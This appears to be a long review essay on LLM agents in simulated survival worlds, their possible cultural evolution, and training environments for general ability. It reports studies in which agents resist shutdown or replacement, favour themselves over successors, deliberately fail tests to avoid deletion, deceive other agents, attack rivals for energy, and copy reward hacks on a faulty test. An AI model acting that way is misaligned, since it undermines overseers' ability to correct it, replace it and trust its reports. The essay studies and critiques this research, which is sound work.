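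In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much the same. So the attacks don't depend on the word "kill". The researchers changed only that phrase, however, and still told each agent in the rules that it could die.

### Paying for every word

Masumori and Ikegami's agents could think as long as they liked without using any energy. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking expensive. Their agents use up energy with every token (a word or piece of a word) that they generate, including their private reasoning:

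energy used = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(size of the model in billions of weights)

A model with 4 billion weights that writes 2,000 tokens uses 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 units of energy, and one with 9 billion weights uses 90 for the same output. Agents earn energy by correctly answering multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and they share the reward if several answer the same question correctly. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

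Each round, the agents first recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses to attempt a question, donate or do nothing. Hansen and colleagues ran five small open models together for 30 rounds and repeated this with five random seeds. In the prompt, they told every agent that survival was its primary motivation. They also told agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version.

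| Model (billions of weights) | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, the small models kept reviving the two large ones, which soon ran out of energy again, and some of the donors shut down as a result. The donations achieved little, since the reported figures add up to 109 active rounds per run without donations and 112 with them. When the researchers deducted the same amount of energy per token from every model, none ran out and none donated.

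These agents rarely sabotaged each other, even when questions were scarce. With half as many questions available, the three small models still survived all 30 competitive rounds. When Hansen and colleagues let agents spoil a question for the others by paying 10 units, only one model did so, four times. However, sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the agent gave up a chance to earn.

The prompt gave survival as the agents' primary motivation, so the experiment can't show whether models try to survive unasked. Another instruction easily outweighed this one. Once the prompt also mentioned the group's total, agents gave away the energy that kept them running. Shutdown was reversible, so this was a smaller sacrifice than permanent death, and results varied a lot between the five runs.

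### Raising the cost of staying alive

If scarcity triggers a survival instinct, agents should become more aggressive as food gets scarcer. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied scarcity step by step. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. In his Survival Arena, 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gather food and tokens on a 9-by-9 grid, and can trade, fight, rest or train. Each agent uses up a fixed amount of food every turn and dies when it has none left.

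The table shows one run for each food cost. The rates per 100 actions, calculated here from Pasichnyk's totals, adjust for agents who die early and so do less of everything.

| Food paid per turn | Turns played | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 | 12.7 |
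| 7 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, but the peak comes from a single game. A second low-pressure run, at a cost of 2, gave 12 trades, close to the first. But in earlier versions of the simulator with the same number of food and token sources, three runs at that cost gave 37, 4 and 0 trades. The run with 37 trades exceeded the medium-pressure peak, so differences of this size can evidently arise without any change in scarcity.

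Attacks are more informative because there were many more of them. They made up roughly a tenth to a seventh of all actions whether food was cheap or expensive, so aggression in this world seems to have been a steady habit rather than a response to hunger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's frequent attacks are also odd, because neither of Masumori and Ikegami's Claude models attacked at all. But the studies used different models, and an attack in the Arena wounds its target without necessarily killing it. The prompts are also worded differently. Pasichnyk stresses that his contains no behavioural hints, but it opens by telling the agent that it is "in a survival arena".

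He also ran one game in which food was easy to get and agents competed to reproduce, and no agent attacked another. That game used a smaller grid and a different list of actions, so it is hard to know why the agents were peaceful.

### A drive, a habit of human writing or a cue

These results leave three explanations open. The models may have a stable drive to keep themselves running. They may have absorbed survival reasoning from human writing, and so continue the scene as a person or an animal in it would. Or the prompt may suggest the behaviour, with its talk of death, offspring and feelings. Each makes different predictions:

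| Explanation | If only the wording changes | If another agent's survival is at stake instead | If the training text said little about survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable drive | Behaviour stays much the same | It weakens | No clear prediction |
| Reasoning learned from text | It changes if the words suggest a different kind of scene | The agent does what a person in that role would do | It weakens |
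| Cues in the prompt | It disappears along with the cues | It depends on the new cues | Little change |

The explanations overlap, since a cue can only call up what the model has learned, and a drive could also come from text. But researchers could separate them fairly well by running the two-agent test with the same arithmetic in two wordings, one about energy and death and the other about a counter that stops an agent's turns at zero. In half the trials, the agent would make decisions for someone else's counter instead of its own. A stable drive should show up in both wordings, but only when the agent's own counter is running down.

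To test whether the behaviour comes from human writing, someone would have to train two models on the same text, but with passages about survival removed for one of them. Nobody seems to have done this, so Masumori and Ikegami's claim about pre-training is an inference. Their own table also shows that GPT-4o attacked in five trials and GPT-4.1 in none, although both learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Something OpenAI did differently during or after pre-training must therefore matter too.

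The results in the table also count against a stable survival drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused to enter the poison. A general urge to stay alive should have made the same models put survival first in both tests.

### What one sentence can do

The best evidence on the effect of wording comes from Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five language-model agents share a simulated fishery and vote on laws, which they write as short programs. In one experiment, eight models cast 5,760 votes on a law that would permanently remove a named agent. The ballots differed only in how scarce fish were, whom the law named, and a short note at the end.

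When there were too few fish for everyone, how often agents voted for their own removal depended heavily on the note they were given, which is hard to reconcile with a stable drive to survive. They did so 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about their duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to act in their own interest.

However, the agents were not just obeying the tone of the note, because the duty note changed almost nothing when fish were plentiful and a sacrifice would have helped nobody. Agents also showed some self-interest without any prompting. In games where they wrote their own removal laws, agents from seven of the eight models supported their law less often if it turned out to remove them than if it removed someone else.

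*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour themselves when asked if a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same test scores both times. A pair of answers counted as biased if the model favoured itself in both roles. Across 23 models and 1,000 scenarios, the rate of bias ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the rate.

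The swap shows that the answers depend on the role and not just on the scores. But a model playing the replacement has no existence to lose, so a model that simply argues for whichever side it is on would give the same answers. The "self" these models defend may therefore be only the role in the prompt.

A survival drive might also be visible inside the model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) connects misbehaviour under threat of dismissal with a "persona vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with a self-preserving character. This is a promising way to detect the behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish a model that wants to survive from one that is playing a character who does, because both could show the same pattern.

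Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea outside simulations. In *OpenLife*, they gave six language-model agents internet access and a fixed budget for their own running costs. The software's standard prompt described an assistant and forbade self-preservation, and at first the agents mostly reacted to messages. After the team removed those instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, the agents acted on their own initiative much more often. The researchers admit that they can't tell how much of this behavior emerged on its own and how much the new description suggested.

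No agent earned enough to cover its own costs, so the team began paying an allowance of 15 dollars a day. One agent later sold a book of its essays to a stranger for 5 dollars. If these models have a survival drive, it did not make them good at supporting themselves. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems that matter for its own survival.

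### The models of late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Sugarscape-style study with late-2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models office-like jobs instead of a grid with food. In these jobs, a simulated person left the agent to decide about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. A language model judged the conversations, and a separate check of the agent's actions showed whether it had done what the person needed.

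Agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Haiku's rate may overstate the problem, because in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which can be sensible. Such large differences between models from the same company again suggest that learning from human text does not automatically produce self-preservation.

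Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios in which the decision stays the same and only the consequences change. These pairs come closest to isolating a drive. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it wouldn't. So a threat to the agent itself does affect its behavior, at least in the pooled results.

In other pairs, agents showed similar resistance when something besides their own survival was at stake. Agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when their memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. They resisted a cost cut more often when it threatened an ordinary piece of software (64%) than when it threatened the agent itself (51%). Agents often seem to be protecting the work or the people who rely on it, but an observer who saw only the refusal to shut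 down would interpret it as self-preservation.

In one check, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%, a much smaller effect than the "game" sentence had on GPT-4o. Either such labels affect newer models less, or the six trials with GPT-4o overstated the effect.

### Sixty copies of one model

Some critics doubt that language models belong in simulated societies. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models behave like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular answers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose less popular answers far less often than people did. This lack of variety matters because many social patterns arise only when individuals differ. Of the 21 studies the paper reviewed, fewer than half checked how varied the agents' behaviour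 was, and most of those found less variety than among humans.

The objection is weaker against a study of the models themselves, where the agents don't need to resemble a human population. But it does apply when Masumori and Ikegami compare their agents with biological ones. They found that the energy at which agents reproduced followed Taylor's law, a pattern from ecology in which the variance grows as a power of the mean, with an exponent of 1.80. Any quantity whose spread is roughly proportional to its average has an exponent near 2, so this is weak evidence that the agents are lifelike.

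Copies of one model also make a small experiment look large. *MicroVerse* (2026), which varies how much water its agents lose at each step, ran the same 25 characters nine times. It treats the resulting 225 life histories as repeated observations of 25 characters, not as 225 independent subjects. It also shows that survival was possible at all three levels of scarcity, because a simple program with perfect navigation stayed alive at each. Other survival worlds could use the same check.

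Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object that these simulations explain very little. They imagine taking a classic model of how new products spread, which has just two adjustable numbers, and rebuilding it with language-model agents that talk to each other. If the new version gives a strange result, the researcher has no number to adjust and has to rewrite prompts without knowing whether that will help. They rate such agents as weak for explaining how a social pattern arises, but strong for role play and training.

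In survival worlds, too, researchers can't make a language model 10% more cautious without changing the rest of its behavior. Epstein and Axtell could double an agent's metabolism in Sugarscape and see what happened to the population, because they had written the rule the agent followed. Hansen and colleagues can still adjust the price of a token this way, and Pasichnyk can adjust the price of a turn, but neither wrote the rules that produce the model's behavior. Researchers can change the prompt, but even a small change can have a large effect. On Rehm's ballots, a single note moved the result from 34% to 91%.

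## Whether populations of language-model agents build a culture

The weights of language-model agents stay fixed, and their offspring run on the same model. A population of them can therefore improve only if agents store what they learn outside themselves, where later agents will find it.

Suppose an agent learns that food in the north grows back after ten steps and writes this on a sign. A later agent reads the sign, times its visits to match, and adds that the western patch recovers faster. A third agent can then plan a route between the two patches. All three start with the same model, but the third gets more food because of what the others wrote. If they had written only greetings, they could have produced just as much text without helping anyone get more food.

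### What makes a culture cumulative

In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) set four conditions for calling a culture cumulative. An individual or group changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change from them, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat so that performance keeps improving. Meerkat pups' learning from adults to eat boiled eggs isn't cumulative culture, because no meerkat improves on the habit.

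Homing pigeons build a culture. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, and repeated this for five generations. The last pairs flew shorter routes than control birds that had practised alone or with the same partner throughout.

Simpler agents can also develop a cumulative culture. *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in artificial navigators who are social and memory-guided* (2022) describes simulated agents that head for a goal, stay near others and remember routes imprecisely. Their routes improved without sophisticated communication or thought. Cumulative culture alone is therefore not a sign of advanced ability. Human culture is remarkable because it produces things that no single person could have invented. Its lineages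 also branch and recombine, and people put old inventions to new uses, as when shipbuilders used iron hinges from cathedral doors for rudders.

Some researchers don't require performance to improve. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) counts a culture as cumulative even if the changes that build up are neutral or harmful. This definition is reasonable for studying how traditions change, but a culture can meet it without improving anything, and such a culture would not lead to more capable AI.

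### Hunger, death and written artefacts

Park and colleagues' Generative Agents (2023) put language-model agents in a sandbox town, where they kept up coherent social lives. But the town hardly changed, and the agents had fixed roles and no need to compete for resources. Project Sid (2024) ran a similar experiment with much larger societies.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, added scarcity, death and lasting artefacts. Twenty founding agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. They lose one unit per step, so an agent that never eats dies after 50 steps, and no agent lives longer than 100. Producing an offspring uses 50 units. Agents can also give energy away, steal it, and message nearby agents. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for 3,000 steps or until every agent had died.

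An artefact in this world is a named piece of text of up to 500 tokens. Its author decides how long it lasts, which can be forever. Agents can read it if they are in the same cell or carrying it, and they can then edit it, pass it on or destroy it. All the agents run on the same 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and they normally remember only the previous step and a short note to themselves. In the main setup, food is scarce and the prompt tells agents that they have no set goal.

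The table gives averages for six of the eight versions. "High novelty" is the share of artefacts that scored above 4.2 out of 5, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Version | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent | High novelty | Longest chain of ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 |
| No motivation in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 | – | 152 |
| Creativity prompt | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | – |
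| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | – | 200 |
| Abundant food, memory of 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 |
| Unreadable artefacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 51 |

Agents with the creativity prompt wrote a lot but neglected food and hardly reproduced, so their populations barely outlived the founders. Populations in the main setup lasted about 17 full lifespans, easily long enough for a culture to develop.

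Some of the artefacts were useful. One agent left markers to find its way around, and others later used them to find food. Agents also compiled survival guides from earlier notes. One agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep others out of its way. Late in one run, agents wrote artefacts ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", and then a series of manifestos calling for independence.

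### Whether the artefacts helped

The comparison gives no sign that the culture improved survival. Populations that could read artefacts should have lived longer if the artefacts passed on useful knowledge about survival, but those that couldn't read them lasted about 580 steps longer on average than those in the main setup. With five runs each, this difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that having less to read made decisions easier.

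Readable artefacts seemed to affect how agents treated one another. Without them, agents stole more energy and helped each other less, and their groups divided labour less. Members of a group were also more likely than outsiders to read its artefacts (41% against 6%), but this comparison is partly circular because the method for finding groups weighted exchanging an artefact ten times as heavily as sending a message.

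A more direct test would put new founders into three copies of the same world. One would contain the artefacts from step 50 of an earlier run, another those from step 1,500, and the third none. If the culture had improved, the founders with the later artefacts should find food faster than the other two groups. The published measures of lifespan, output and text complexity can't show whether the culture improved, because none of them compares the skill of later generations with that of the first.

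Text can become more elaborate without becoming more useful. For example, an artefact called "energy share hub" scored 4 out of 5 for novelty. Its author told readers to activate it to transfer 10 units of energy, but artefacts in this world can only be read, so activating it would do nothing.

### A language model as the judge

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each artefact for novelty by comparing it with all earlier ones in the same run. Most artefacts in every version scored zero. In the main setup, only about one artefact in 250 got a medium score (0.19%) or a high one (0.21%).

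The high scores are not always impressive either. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at the start of a run, when there was little or nothing to compare it with. Long runs are at a disadvantage because an idea counts as new only once while repetitions accumulate, which may partly explain why the short-lived populations with abundant food scored higher. The near-tie between the creativity prompt and the main setup also means little, because about 20 agents writing 9.62 artefacts each in five runs produce roughly a thousand artefacts, and 0.19% of that is two.

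The researchers averaged five scores per artefact, which reduces random variation but can't correct a bias present in all the model's scores. The paper mentions a comparison with human assessments but reports no results from it.

Ancestry is even harder to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 inferred which earlier artefacts had influenced each new one from what the agent could see and remember when writing it. In the version with unreadable artefacts, the longest chains still averaged 51 links. Some of those links may be real, since agents could remember their own writing and hear about other artefacts in messages. But because the method finds long chains even when agents cannot read the artefacts, a chain of 175 links is not solid evidence that agents improved on one another's work 175 times.

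*TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative culture can arise among language-model agents. It presents decent evidence that agents altered text and passed it on, but weak evidence that the changes improved anyone's performance, which Mesoudi and Thornton consider essential to cumulative culture. Branching and recombination, which they treat as extras, are easier to find in the paper than improvement.

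### Abundant food and a longer memory

Agents with abundant food were more aggressive and defended territory more often. The researchers take this as evidence that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation. But agents in this version also remembered 20 steps instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of food.

The version with scarce food and a 20-step memory is the fairer comparison. Its populations lasted 755 steps, compared with 1,671 in the main setup and 419 with abundant food. About three quarters of the drop from 1,671 to 419 therefore appears when only the memory changes. The rest may be due to the food, but five runs per version are too few to be sure.

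The researchers also write that agents with abundant food rarely built on earlier work. Their artefacts had shorter chains of ancestry, but their runs were also shorter. Dividing the longest chain by the steps survived gives about 10 links per 100 steps in the main setup, 24 with abundant food, and 26 with scarce food and the longer memory. Chains may grow fastest early on, which would raise the rate for short runs. Still, these figures don't suggest that abundance made agents less inclined to reuse artefacts.

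### What gets through a short note

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured the improvement that *TerraLingua* leaves uncertain, using 56 small worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to work out that some of the lamps display the right dial settings. An agent can score up to five marks in each life. The layout changes between lives but the rules stay the same, so a successor can't just repeat a winning sequence of actions.

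In the main experiment, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information and 4.96 when given the rules. In the later lives, agents in the chain averaged 3.77 and the single agent averaged 4.41.

Knowledge accumulated and improved performance, but the chain learned more slowly than one agent with a long memory. Depending on the model, the chain's eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 lives. This falls well short of a culture that produces what no individual could. In an earlier experiment that Liu cites, chains of people playing video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, though those players didn't face a new layout each time.

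Liu then looked for the cause on the ten worlds where each model lost most. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the averages in the later lives were:

| What the next player received | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The whole record | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the same agent kept playing | 4.24 |

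Replacing the agent did no harm, and the length limit explains only part of the loss. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. An agent might see a lamp blink and leave the blink out of its summary because it seemed meaningless. If its successor sees another blink, it can't compare the two. Asking the agents to revise the old summary, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, hardly helped.

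The notes themselves show why progress slows. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89% of the time. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. If s is the share of facts that a note gets right, then roughly:

share in the next note = 0.89 × s + 0.14 × (1 − s)

The first notes got 30% right. The formula predicts 48% by the fifth note and a ceiling of 56%, where each new note loses as many facts as it gains. Liu measured 50% from the fifth note onwards. Doubling the rate at which agents supply missing facts, or halving the rate at which they lose existing ones, would raise the ceiling to 72%. The formula wrongly treats all facts as equally hard to discover, but it shows how a culture can stall even when agents pass on nearly everything they know.

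### A habit that spreads and disappears

A population can also pass on bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents wrote code to solve programming problems, each of which had one faulty test that a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test and told them to report any task they could not complete.

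Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that could read a record of their colleagues' submissions, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Later experiments changed one detail of the record at a time, so they provide much stronger evidence of influence than the ancestry inferred in *TerraLingua*. For example, adding a line to the record to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

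The agents seem to have learned both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. Of 68 lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who had seen a cheat still cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

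Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had been accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. In networks where the honest agents he had planted stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% where those agents posted warnings.

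But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, against 32% for those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Cheating spread quickly among agents who could see an example, but it mostly failed to pass to their successors. Vaid's agents also didn't build on one another's cheats to produce anything more advanced, so they showed social learning without a cumulative culture.

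### Out of the sandbox

OpenLife tests whether similar habits can develop outside a simulation. Masumori and colleagues gave its six agents internet access and a limited budget, then followed them for about twelve weeks. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began keeping a trust rating for each contact. One exposed a fraudulent job marketplace and warned the others, so they didn't have to discover the fraud themselves.

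The agents also designed institutions. An agent's peers sign a digital fingerprint of its memory to prove that it is the same agent as before. If its host computer fails, the others must agree that the agent is dead before an encrypted copy can move elsewhere. These inventions are more practical than a text portal that can't transfer energy. However, people created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents asked for, so it is hard to tell how much the agents could have built without human help.

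OpenLife also has no generations. The team's daily allowance keeps all six agents alive, so they never have to teach a newcomer. The nearest thing to inheritance occurs within each agent, which starts every session without memories and reads files left by an earlier session. One agent rewrote its file to begin "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

This resembles Liu's chain of notes, except that OpenLife also keeps a searchable network of memories. The first agent's network had 2,690 entries after ten weeks. In a test with twelve questions, searching the network gave slightly more relevant answers than putting an index of the whole memory into the prompt, and used less than 4% as much text. Liu similarly recommends keeping the original record, so that a later agent can return to evidence that an earlier one didn't understand.

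### Keeping only what works

A culture also needs a way of keeping good ideas and dropping bad ones. In *TerraLingua*, an artefact's author can set it to last forever, whether or not it helps anyone.

One solution is to let only successful agents teach. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents decide how much to donate to one another. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents.

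Even that rise in cooperation might not be due to selection. If a model tends to make strategies a little kinder when it rewrites them, cooperation will increase regardless of which agents survive. The market study therefore includes a version without selection. *TerraLingua* would benefit from a similar control, because a model that tends to write about collaboration will produce many collaboration plans even if they achieve nothing.

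Another solution is to have agents check ideas before storing them. In Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), small language models solved math problems, checked one another's answers, stored the solutions that passed, and then trained on them. Their average scores on math tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, and peer checking contributed most to keeping the gains.

Zhuang's agents didn't need food and couldn't die, so their success didn't depend on a survival world. They also changed their weights, which *TerraLingua*'s agents can't do. Designers of a survival world could adopt both steps by testing which artefacts help newcomers find food and training the next generation on those. The agents would then start life with some of what their predecessors had learned, instead of having to find the right sign.

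## Which training environments produce general ability

A population that passed on everything it learned would still learn only what its world rewards. Bejjani and colleagues' agents could become very good at crossing a beach without learning any chemistry. For a survival world to lead to advanced AI, its agents would need general ability, meaning skill at many tasks unlike the ones they trained on.

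### When the best policy is out of reach

Richard Ngo, the AI safety researcher who suggested that agents might pick up general skills by gathering virtual food, asked in 2020 which environments would produce such skills. He distinguished between how much better a generally intelligent agent would do in an environment than a narrow one, and how readily training there leads to a generally intelligent agent. An environment can give such agents a large advantage even if training there is very unlikely to produce them.

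In an invented example, an agent that wanders at random finds 20 meals a day. It can memorise up to five places where food grows, and each adds 8 meals, so an agent that memorises all five finds 60. It could also become a planner that predicts where food will appear and works out the best route. A complete planner has five parts and finds 95 meals. The table shows two worlds that differ only in how many meals an incomplete planner finds.

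| Parts of the planner in place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals if the parts are useless alone | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 95 |
| Meals if each part helps | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 |

Training makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. In the world where the parts of a planner are useless alone, the agent memorises all five places, reaches 60 meals and stays there, because adding one part would reduce its score by 2 meals. In the other world, planning is equally valuable, but each part also helps by itself. The agent there gains more from adding a part (15 meals) than from memorising a place (8), so training builds the planner. In Avida, the logic function EQU likewise never evolved unless simpler functions also earned rewards.

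Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments both favour general intelligence and lead learners to it. According to the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that contain many separate tasks, and most learners get stuck with narrow skills. Whether either hypothesis is true depends on the training method. A perfect optimiser could jump straight to general intelligence, but Ngo had in mind methods like today's, which improve a learner in small steps.

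### Ngo's case for hard paths

AI researchers have repeatedly expected tasks such as chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, and then watched narrow programs master them. Training rewards an agent for the tasks it is trained on, and a large neural network can usually learn those without developing general ability. Such networks can even memorise random answers. Researchers can add more tasks, but they have no direct way to reward an agent for being good at tasks it has never seen.

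Humans became general enough to do mathematics, which evolution never selected for. But Ngo lists many things that may have helped, including large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If humans needed most of these at once, someone designing a training environment could easily leave out something essential. We can't tell from human evolution how common the right conditions are, because only creatures that had them could ask the question.

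Ngo also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as a human has, with no extra weight or energy use, and letting their brains but not their bodies evolve for about a hundred million years. He expects most species to gain additional narrow skills but never discover scientific laws, because they live alone, have no use for language or cannot handle complex tools. Something similar happened on a very small scale in Bejjani and colleagues' worlds. Larger networks mined no more reliably than small ones, presumably because agents on the beach had no use for a bigger brain.

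### Two early replies

The writer Gwern replied that environments were not what held AI back in 2020. A lack of simulators had not kept researchers from solving Go, the standard set of 57 Atari games still contained unsolved problems, and OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 without using all of its text even once. Ngo answered that progress on existing tests was irrelevant. If researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, but didn't know what to train on, Ngo argued, environments would be the bottleneck.

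Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that AI could skip some of evolution's hardest problems. Language is hard to evolve because speaking and understanding are each useless without the other. Similarly, animals gain little from the talents a technological society needs until they live in one. A learner that starts with human language avoids both problems. Byrnes thought GPT-3 had already learned many human-like concepts from text and was limited by its architecture rather than its environment.

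Ngo accepted the point about language but doubted that predicting text would be enough to produce reasoning. Deep Blue had shown that a machine could excel at chess without general intelligence, and he saw GPT-3 as similar but much weaker evidence about fluent writing.

Byrnes was right about language. In the following years, models that started from human text became far more general than anything that had learned in a simulated ecology. He seems to have been wrong about the architecture, since models of the same basic design later learned to reason. Ngo was partly right too, because developers still had to choose further tasks after text prediction, and they got much of that reasoning by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

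### XLand and its generated games

DeepMind tried to produce general agents without human text by training them on tasks too varied for narrow skills to be enough. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them.

A program lays out floors and ramps, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. It gives each player a goal made of simple conditions, such as holding one object while standing near another. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and players earn a point for each step at which their goal is met. They cannot see one another's goals. These few elements can be combined into a huge number of games. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker's only condition is to see the hider, and the hider's is not to be seen.

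Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. So the program first had the agent try each task ten times and compared its results with those of a player that moved at random. It used the task for training only if the agent clearly did better than the random player, the random player did badly, and the agent had not yet mastered the task. For example, it might require the agent to beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten tries. The program adjusted these thresholds as the agents improved. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection step, the agents' 10th-percentile score, which reflects performance on their weaker tasks, fell by about 65%.

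Training ran for five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The final agents earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. This is a low bar, because one point out of 900 was enough, but the agents also played capture the flag and hide-and-seek reasonably well without having trained on either.

Some of their successes looked like improvisation. In one test, an agent had to reach a pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation it had never faced in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. The researchers mention that the agent may have been looking for a way up, or may simply have learned to move objects around when nothing else worked.

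The agents failed at things their training worlds had left out. They fell into a chasm and stayed there, because no training world contained a place they couldn't get out of. They could not build several ramps to climb several floors. When another player was following them, they also failed to lead that player to a particular spot, which would have required working out what the player wanted.

On a set of hand-made tasks, the XLand agents scored 39% of the 900-point maximum without practice and 77% after about 30 minutes of training on each task. Agents that started from scratch reached 9% in the same time and scored zero on most of the tasks. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had gained almost nothing from their earlier training when they faced new tasks, so the variety of XLand's training tasks does seem to explain why earlier training helped its agents. But the new tasks still used the same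 physics, objects and controls as the old ones.

### AdA learns new rules

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to cope with changes in how the world worked. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules by which objects turn into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace both. The agent often couldn't see part or all of a rule, so it had to experiment to learn which objects to combine and which combinations would prevent it from reaching its goal.

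AdA played each task several times in a row. The world reset after each try, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use what it had just learned. Over 100 billion steps, training adjusted its weights to make it better at learning from these tries. The weights stayed fixed during the tests, so any improvement from one try to the next had to come from memory. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn. Evolution similarly produced animals that learn during their lives.

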